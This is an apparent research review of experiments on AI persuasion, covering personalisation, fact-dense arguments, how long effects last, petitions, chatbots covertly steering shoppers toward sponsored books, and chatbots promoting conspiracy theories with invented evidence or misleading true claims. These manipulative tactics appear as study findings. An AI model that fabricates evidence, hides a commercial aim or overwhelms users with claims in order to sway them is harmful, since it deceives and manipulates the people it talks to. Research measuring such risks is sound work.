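Many warnings about AI persuasion concern personalisation, in which a chatbot uses someone's age, politics or personality to choose its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three versions. In the simplest, the prompt included the participant's first rating and their reasons for it. In the other two, the researchers trained either the persuading model or the reward model on conversations supplemented with that information and the participant's age, gender, party and other characteristics. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point.

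Even without these details, every chatbot could adapt to what the participant typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of knowing more in advance. The value of adapting during the conversation could be larger.

Personalisation seemed to have a larger effect in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, where it raised the odds of closer agreement with GPT-4 by an estimated 49%. But the confidence interval in their corrected analysis runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, so the result is compatible with the small effect in the much larger British experiments.

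Other studies also disagree about the benefit of personalisation. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) found a statistically significant benefit from matching short messages to the reader in 20 of 33 tests. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them, while appeals that addressed the wrong kind of person did worse in both. Experiments that compare a matched message with a mismatched one may therefore overstate the benefit of personalisation, because part of the difference is the harm done by the mismatch. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) tested assistants that argued against expert recommendations in everyday tasks, and the most persuasive was a neutral one that did not tailor its advice.

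Message length might explain some of this disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, which left room for only a few arguments, and personal details could have helped it select them. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation can cover many arguments without using personal details to select the one that will matter to the participant. If this is right, personal details should help most when messages are short. Researchers could test that by varying message length and personal details in the same experiment.

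### The case for facts

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to present a lot of facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points.

Two well-known techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing connects a policy to the participant's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the participant's views. Broockman and Kalla's canvassers succeeded with a similar form of deep canvassing on people's doorsteps, so the technique itself may be sound. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could work less well when an AI uses it, for instance if people think the AI has less empathy than a human.

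To find out why the information prompt worked, the study measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims, in more than 91,000 conversations. "A train from London to Paris emits 90% less carbon than a flight" is fact-checkable, whereas "trains are better for the environment" would be hard to check. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

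Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasive effect. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained. More persuasive conditions also tended to produce less accurate claims.

However, the number of claims explains some gains better than others. Using the reward model to select the Llama models' responses added 2.32 points but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those points. The first few claims in a conversation might matter more than later ones, but it seems more likely that the reward model also chose better arguments or wording.

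Another way to test the role of facts is to tell chatbots not to use them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this before elections in Canada and Poland, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Chatbots arguing for the Canadian candidate Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when told to avoid facts and evidence. This instruction made no detectable difference to stated vote choice for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate. Chen and colleagues add that a model may perform worse in general when it can't use facts, so the missing facts may not fully explain the smaller effect in the Poilievre conversations.

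Newer models may supply more claims without special training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the rate in the 2025 experiments. The researchers think the newer model is the most obvious explanation, though they did not compare models directly. This chatbot's conversations had fewer messages, so the difference per conversation was smaller, at about 8.5 claims compared with 5.6.

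### Slowing the AI to human speed

The strongest test of the information account comes from the 2026 contest. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited a version of the AI to human message length and speed, and compared it with the coached debaters.

They controlled the speed by adding delays that averaged 92 seconds. Length was harder to control because the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted each model's limit every day with a formula:

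next limit = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already complete. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, its next limit would be (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. This would bring the final average back to 51 if the model complied.

At full speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points. At human speed, its lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. The slower conversations had almost as many turns as the fast ones (6.4 against 6.5), so people getting tired of waiting and leaving doesn't explain why the AI lost its lead.

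The changes in participants' ratings also fit the information account. When the AI was slower and briefer, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by 6 to 7 points, while ratings for how human-like it seemed rose by 7.5 points.

The trial assigned participants to the fast or slow AI at random, so it is good evidence that writing long messages quickly makes AI more persuasive. AI may have other strengths too, since even the slower AI matched coached debaters, who were about twice as persuasive as random online workers.

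### Do the claims themselves persuade people?

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the number of claims with the persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The relationship was about equally strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone, so it doesn't merely reflect a difference between people and AI.

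This strong correlation could still mislead, because it rests on only 13 averages and persuaders who make more claims usually write more words as well. The slowed-down AI doesn't resolve this, because the researchers changed how much it wrote and how fast at the same time, and they never varied the number of claims while keeping both constant. When they included both claims and words in one statistical model, claims were more closely related to persuasion, which supports the information account but can't prove it.

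The debaters' results don't fit the simplest version of that account. Even after coaching, they made only between four and five claims per conversation, while the slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Going from 37 claims to 12 had reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and on the same logarithmic scale, going from 12 to four or five should reduce it by another 3 or 4 points. The debaters must have made up for this in some other way, perhaps by choosing better claims. In the researchers' own analysis, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than their number of claims would predict, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

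Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular participant. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They also suggest that long, fast messages might give people less opportunity to think of objections, in which case speed itself would matter.

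Confident language is a less likely explanation. The quiz study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that words expressing certainty helped explain the AI's advantage. But the AI in the 2026 contest used fewer of these words than its human rivals, and adjusting for their use did not reduce its lead.

People might also trust a message more because they think a computer wrote it. Participants in the contest did not know whether their partner was an AI, but other experiments have varied what people believed about the source. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that a chatbot could still talk people out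 of conspiracy theories when the researchers called it an expert, implying that it was human. A chatbot's reputation can still matter, though. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

Facts may help human persuaders too. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher said it was an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. But in the later contest, groups of people who made more claims were also more persuasive.

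### When asking for facts backfired

The information prompt did not help every model. Chen and colleagues compared commercial chatbots using the prompt from the 2025 experiments, and on average it was no better than a basic instruction to persuade. The table shows the effect of each prompt on the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, in percentage points.

| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
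|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the margins of error, so they are weak evidence that the prompt helped. The loss for GPT-4.1 is clearer, at 4.4 points with a standard error of about 1.6. GPT-5 lost more than twice as much, but that estimate is less precise because the prompt's effect varied between issues. Still, losses for two OpenAI models are hard to dismiss as chance.

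To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations in which sources and numbers were more prominent did not change people's attitudes more than others did. Calls to action, such as urging someone to contact their state representative, had the strongest positive association with attitude change, and GPT-5 made them unusually often with the basic prompt. Arguing against the participant and hedging were both associated with smaller changes.

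These associations don't show which strategies work. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the participant has already started to agree, and it may argue more with someone who resists. The ratings also don't measure information density. A chatbot can make twenty checkable claims without naming a source, or build its whole case around one prominent statistic.

The two sets of experiments may have had different results because the newer GPT models already used plenty of facts, so asking for more would add little and might push out other things that helped, such as calls to action. The choice of issues may also matter. Chen and colleagues tested only two, while the 2025 experiments covered hundreds. New facts should have less effect where people have already heard most of the arguments. Consistent with this, the AI's lead in the 2026 contest was smaller among participants who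 knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). Counting the claims GPT-5 made with each prompt would help test the first explanation. If the information prompt greatly increased the number of claims while halving the effect, claims alone could not explain why a chatbot is persuasive.

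## Do the effects last, and do they change votes and actions?

Most of the attitude change from a conversation with a chatbot fades within months, though a small part can last for most of a year. Chatbots can also get people to sign petitions, give small sums to charity and choose one product over another. Nobody has yet shown that they change how people vote, because the election experiments recorded only what people said they would do.

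### After one month and after ten

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month later. GPT-4o's immediate effect had shrunk to 36% of its original size in one set of conversations and 42% in another, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

The follow-up to the 2026 contest came after a much longer gap, between five and ten months after the conversations, with a median of ten. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed a policy rated it again.

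| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI still had a small effect, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The AI kept 14% of its original effect and the humans kept 5%, but these shares are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion fades more slowly. The humans could have kept as much as a quarter of their effect, and the AI as little as 3%.

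The researchers had published a plan for the contest in advance but not for this follow-up, though they used the same statistical models for both. About three in ten people did not return. Return rates were similar whether people had talked with an AI or a person, and the AI's lead remained after adjustments for who was missing.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain as politeness. Someone who raised a rating to please the researchers would have little reason to do it again ten months later. This is good evidence that some of the original 12.9 points was real persuasion, but we can't tell how much of the other 11 points was persuasion that faded and how much was never real.

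The loss probably slows over time, because losing 60% of the effect every month would leave almost nothing after ten months. This comparison is rough, because the two projects used different models and policies.

The fundraising experiment's effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1 and again let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Neither the people who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

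These follow-ups mostly measure what remains of a single conversation about a topic, whereas many people use the same chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect or make it larger. They might also make people more wary, as in the quiz study, where people followed Claude less as the quiz went on. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

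### The "third" that remained among voters

In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, but that figure is less certain than it sounds.

Lin and colleagues measured how much each person's rating changed right after the conversation and estimated that 34% of that change remained at the follow-up. But ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose a man whose true rating is 70 drags the slider to 65 by mistake before the conversation, then answers 70 both right afterward and a month later. In this calculation, the chatbot appears to have persuaded him permanently.

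The researchers adjusted for people's first ratings, but this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the chatbot changed nobody's mind and every rating contained a random error. If V is the variance of people's true views and N the variance of the errors, the calculation would give:

share that seems to last = V ÷ (2V + N)

When the errors are small compared with the differences between people, this is just under 0.5. A result of 0.34 could therefore appear without any lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is correlational, but prefer it because it can detect smaller effects. They tested it on simulated data, but the simulated first ratings contained no errors.

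Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up avoids this problem, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot. By that measure, 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The share who said they would vote for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot (0.4 to 5.5), but there was no such difference for Trump.

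The experiment may also have understated how long the effects would last in a campaign. At the end of the first session, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and that they shouldn't treat its messages as impartial advice. A campaign would be unlikely to add such a warning.

### Candidate ratings and stated votes

The US experiment ran in late August and early September 2024 with 2,306 participants. Each person first chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, such as immigration or integrity, and explained why. The chatbot received these answers and could search the internet during the three rounds of conversation. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump).

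Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. According to Science in Poland, the Canadian conversations took place in the week before the federal election and the Polish ones in the two weeks before the presidential election.

In these three experiments, the researchers compared people who had talked with opposing chatbots. There was no neutral control group, so the table shows the gap between the two groups. The last two columns give the gap in the share who said they would vote for each candidate "if the election were today".

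| Election | Candidate rating | Would vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | Would vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 points | 3.1 pp | 2.2 pp |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points | 8.4 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 9.9 points | 9.5 pp | 6.3 pp |

If the opposing chatbots were equally persuasive, each accounted for half of the gap in ratings, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland.

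404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, four times the effect of video advertisements in 2016 and 2020. But the 3.9 points come only from people who opposed the chatbot's candidate and so had the most room to move. The figure also compares their answers before and after the chat, and people who start near the end of a scale tend to answer closer to the middle when asked again. The average effect of 1.4 points is close to that of the presidential advertisements Coppock and colleagues tested. David Rand, one of the researchers, described the US result in Scientific American as "not a huge effect".

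The effects were much larger on a less familiar subject. Lin and colleagues asked 500 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among strong opponents, those who talked with a chatbot in favour of the measure were 14.8 points more supportive than a control group. A chatbot against the measure lowered strong supporters' ratings by 5.6 points. Among people in between, support was 22.7 points higher after talking with the chatbot in favour than after talking with the one against. These groups were small, however, with only 99 strong opponents, and the interval for the opponents' result runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points.

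The US chatbots were also meant to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the opponent's supporters from voting. Encouragement worked a little. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking with the pro-Harris one, and the corresponding difference for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Discouragement had no detectable effect. More than half of the participants had already put their likelihood of voting at 100 out of 100, so encouragement had little room to raise the ratings, but discouragement had plenty of room to lower them.

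### From a stated vote to a ballot

A person who says "I would vote for Carney" in a survey may later change their mind or stay at home. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one referee objected that the US study had not measured real behaviour such as turnout. The referee also doubted that a shift of two or three points would matter in a national election, where many other messages compete for voters' attention. Another referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale, since a move from 100 to 98 does not change a person's vote.

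It's also unclear how people would respond to a chatbot they knew belonged to a campaign. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, the researchers told US participants that the AI was neutral and that the study's purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. This may have made them trust the chatbot more.

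Ballots are secret, so measuring real votes would be difficult. Researchers could use public records to check whether participants voted, but not whom they voted for. They could also offer a chatbot in randomly selected areas and compare the vote counts with those in other areas. This would need very many conversations, because a small effect on a few residents would barely change an area's total.

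### Signing petitions

Signatures are easier to observe. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, on causes that included nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The conversations took about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models and new prompts, but also some different petitions, so we can't tell what produced the larger effect.

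In the first experiment, the researchers also measured how much money and effort people would give. Participants received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could donate part of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked with a persuasive chatbot gave 8 pence more on average than the control group. Participants could then earn further donations for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. Those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot made only 2.3 more clicks on average than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

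In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of getting people to act. The table shows the three most effective and the least effective.

| Strategy | What the model did | Increase in signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 pp |
| Concrete plans | Helped people decide when, where and how they would act | 21.2 pp |
| Growing commitment | Led people from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 pp |
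| Facts about the issue | Presented evidence that the cause was important and urgent | 16.2 pp |

The other four strategies were stirring up emotion, telling people they were the kind of person who acts on their values, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and explaining what individual actions achieve. All eight strategies increased signing, and the most effective was only 7.5 points ahead of the least effective.

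### Why attitudes and signatures came apart

Facts about the issue had changed attitudes the most in the 2025 experiments, but here they produced the fewest extra signatures. There was already a hint of this in the first petition experiment. The prompt that asked for facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but signing rose by almost the same amount, 12 points with the facts prompt and 13 with the others.

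The near-zero correlation between the effects on support and on signing in the first experiment (0.05) was therefore unsurprising. The correlation across the eight strategies in the second experiment was similar (0.18).

With so few conditions, these correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The correlations also compare conditions rather than individuals. People who like a petition may well be more likely to sign it, even if the chatbots that increase liking most don't produce the most signatures.

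There is better evidence that different things change attitudes and actions. In conditions where participants said they had learned more from the conversation, the effect on support was much larger (a correlation of 0.87), but the effect on signing was not (−0.15). The second experiment found nearly identical correlations, 0.85 and −0.16.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain this by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation, as political campaigners do. Persuasion in this narrow sense wins over unconvinced people, while mobilisation gets supporters to act. In both experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

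A chatbot can hardly increase the support of a woman who already wants to protect trees, but it can get her to sign a petition by mentioning it and helping her decide to sign now. It may convince a man who sees no need to protect trees that they matter more than he thought, and still leave him far from signing. Facts would then help with the man, while the woman mainly needs a reason to act today. The US election experiment fits this pattern, since the chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among opponents and the likelihood of voting mostly among supporters.

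The researchers looked for this split only after seeing their data, so it needs to be tested in a study planned for that purpose. If the split holds, experiments that measure only attitudes will miss one of the main ways a campaign could use a chatbot.

It also matters less for some actions than for others if attitudes fade. A petition signature still counts after the signer has forgotten the conversation, but a change of mind in September affects a November vote only if it lasts until then. Signing a petition takes little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing harder actions, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

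### Choosing a product

Shopping offers another way to study behaviour. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time.

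Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
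|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| A chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot promoted them and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The conversation alone made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books. That share rose sharply when the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote them. Warnings and labels lowered it by 5.7 points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The chatbot was less effective when it hid its aim, because it held back some of its techniques, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict.

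The chatbots praised the sponsored books and wrote 67 more words about them than about the others. But praise was too common to explain why some conversations succeeded and others failed. The best predictors of success were warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that chatbots can steer people by making some products sound dull, which is a different kind of influence from the fact-filled arguments in the political experiments.

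To find out whether participants really wanted the books they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the five groups. When participants then learned which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer kept theirs in the groups where a chatbot had promoted the sponsored books. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced participants.

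Perhaps few people cared much about any of the books. Even though the average title cost $7.40, most people preferred a dollar. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two novels is easy to steer from one to the other, and may be just as content with the second. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect such a choice in one session when shoppers aren't spending their own money, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot could do the same with a car or a pension.

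## Can AI mislead people as easily as it informs them?

On average, chatbots have changed people's beliefs about as much by arguing for false conspiracy theories as by arguing against them. This counts against the old hope that truth has an advantage in argument because it usually has more and better evidence behind it. If truth had this advantage, making persuasion easier would mostly help whoever had the better case. But a persuader who is free to lie isn't limited to real evidence and can invent whatever would be most convincing.

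### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The chatbot argued only for the truth, so the study couldn't show whether it would be less persuasive when arguing for a falsehood.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans described a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and they rated their belief again. The researchers chose uncertain people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other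 ways, which would have made the two effects hard to compare. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points. The researchers had removed almost all the safeguards from the first version of GPT-4o by training it further. The models had permission to lie in every row except the third.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
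|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, its effects when arguing for and against the theories were too similar to tell apart. Among the newer models, Claude was somewhat more persuasive arguing for the theories and Gemini was more persuasive arguing against them, so neither direction had a consistent advantage. GPT-5.2, another newer model, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

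There was no control group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. Its absence matters little here. If answering the question twice had raised every rating by a point, the effects in the first row would still be about equal, at 12.6 and 13.1 points.

The averages don't show that, in the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Part of this difference may arise because the average participant started at 55, and so could fall 55 points but rise only 45.

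People also gave up their new beliefs readily. After a chatbot argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and fell to 10% after the correction. But the correction came immediately and answered the exact claims the person had just read, which would rarely happen when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

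### Misleading people with true claims

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely changed its effect against them. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The instruction reduced the model's effect in two ways. In 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as before. By these figures, each change accounts for roughly half of the reduction.

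The effect that remained shows that true claims can mislead too. A chatbot could say that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, but leave out that the white trails behind ordinary aircraft are condensed water. Checking each sentence would reveal no errors. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", and it seems to have been common even when the models were allowed to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

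### What people would share

A belief does more damage if people pass it on. In the last of the four experiments, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. They did not publish the posts, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

Chatbots had a clearly larger effect on what people were willing to post when they argued for the truth. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction.

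One explanation is that people are careful about what they say in public, because spreading a false story can harm their reputation. If so, a chatbot that raises doubts about a theory can stop someone from posting it without changing their mind. This protects other people more than it protects the person in the conversation, who may still act on the belief in private.

### When the facts are not yet in

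A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of evidence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories that were only days old. They recruited 472 people soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 soon after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All suspected some kind of conspiracy. One group discussed their theory with a chatbot that argued against it, another read a list of the known facts, and a control group chatted about something else.

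The chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points in both experiments, compared with the control group. It also outperformed the list of facts, by 5.6 points after the attempt on Trump and 6.5 after Kirk's death. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, and the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked what would count as evidence, and recommended reliable sources. This suggests that chatbots can persuade people without many facts. The effect was smaller than in the experiments on older theories, though those involved different people.

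The evidence on later effects is mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with the chatbot about the first one had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth. But after a shooting at a church in Michigan a few weeks after Kirk's death, earlier conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on what people suspected. They did reduce belief in conspiracies in general by 3.3 points, though the interval around that estimate almost reaches zero.

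No chatbot argued for a conspiracy in these two experiments. In the first days after an attack, people spreading rumours can invent details that nobody can yet disprove, so the balance between misleading and informing people might be worse than it is for older theories.

### How accurate are persuasive chatbots?

Both sides of a political argument can usually cite true facts, so a chatbot has less need to invent any. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

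In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. Conversations in these conditions also contained about four times as many claims (22.1 instead of 5.6), so a participant would have read between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. Accuracy was also lower with the prompt that asked for facts: 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts.

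David Rand, who worked on these experiments, told Science News that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and turn to weaker ones. On this view, chatbots persuade people by making many claims, and the errors are a side effect.

To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a large Llama model told to use fabricated information with the same model given the ordinary information prompt. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, while the persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. This is a weak test, because the model told to fabricate made only one more inaccurate claim in every 40.

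Other results also suggest that inaccurate claims don't make AI more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those in which more claims were inaccurate were not more persuasive. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate and did not make the models detectably less persuasive. When Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted conspiracy theories, Claude made the fewest false claims (41%, compared with 89% for Gemini and 82% for Grok) and raised belief at least as much as the others. These models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

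A false claim can persuade people about as well as a true one. In the 2026 contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If people had ignored the inaccurate claims, the number of accurate ones should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total.

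This also explains why the accuracy instruction had such a large effect when chatbots argued for conspiracy theories. A chatbot defending a flight tax can replace a false statistic with a true one. Far fewer true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked, so the same instruction rules out much of what a chatbot could say in its favor.

### Can people tell?

Participants in the 2026 contest could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Their ratings of how far the persuader had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, which means the two measures shared a quarter of 1% of their variation. Both accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

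Experience with a chatbot may help people judge whether to trust it, if they find out whether its earlier answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they trusted the chatbot in the fifth 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, no more often than one that had always been wrong (48%).

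These questions were so hard that students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. People therefore knew little that they could check the chatbot against. The truth did have an advantage when participants were already very confident in their answer. Liu and colleagues' quiz for money was easier, but Claude still had similar effects in both directions. When it argued for the right answer, the share of people choosing that answer was about 19 percentage points higher than among people who took the quiz alone. When it argued for the wrong answer, the share choosing the wrong answer was about 16 points higher.

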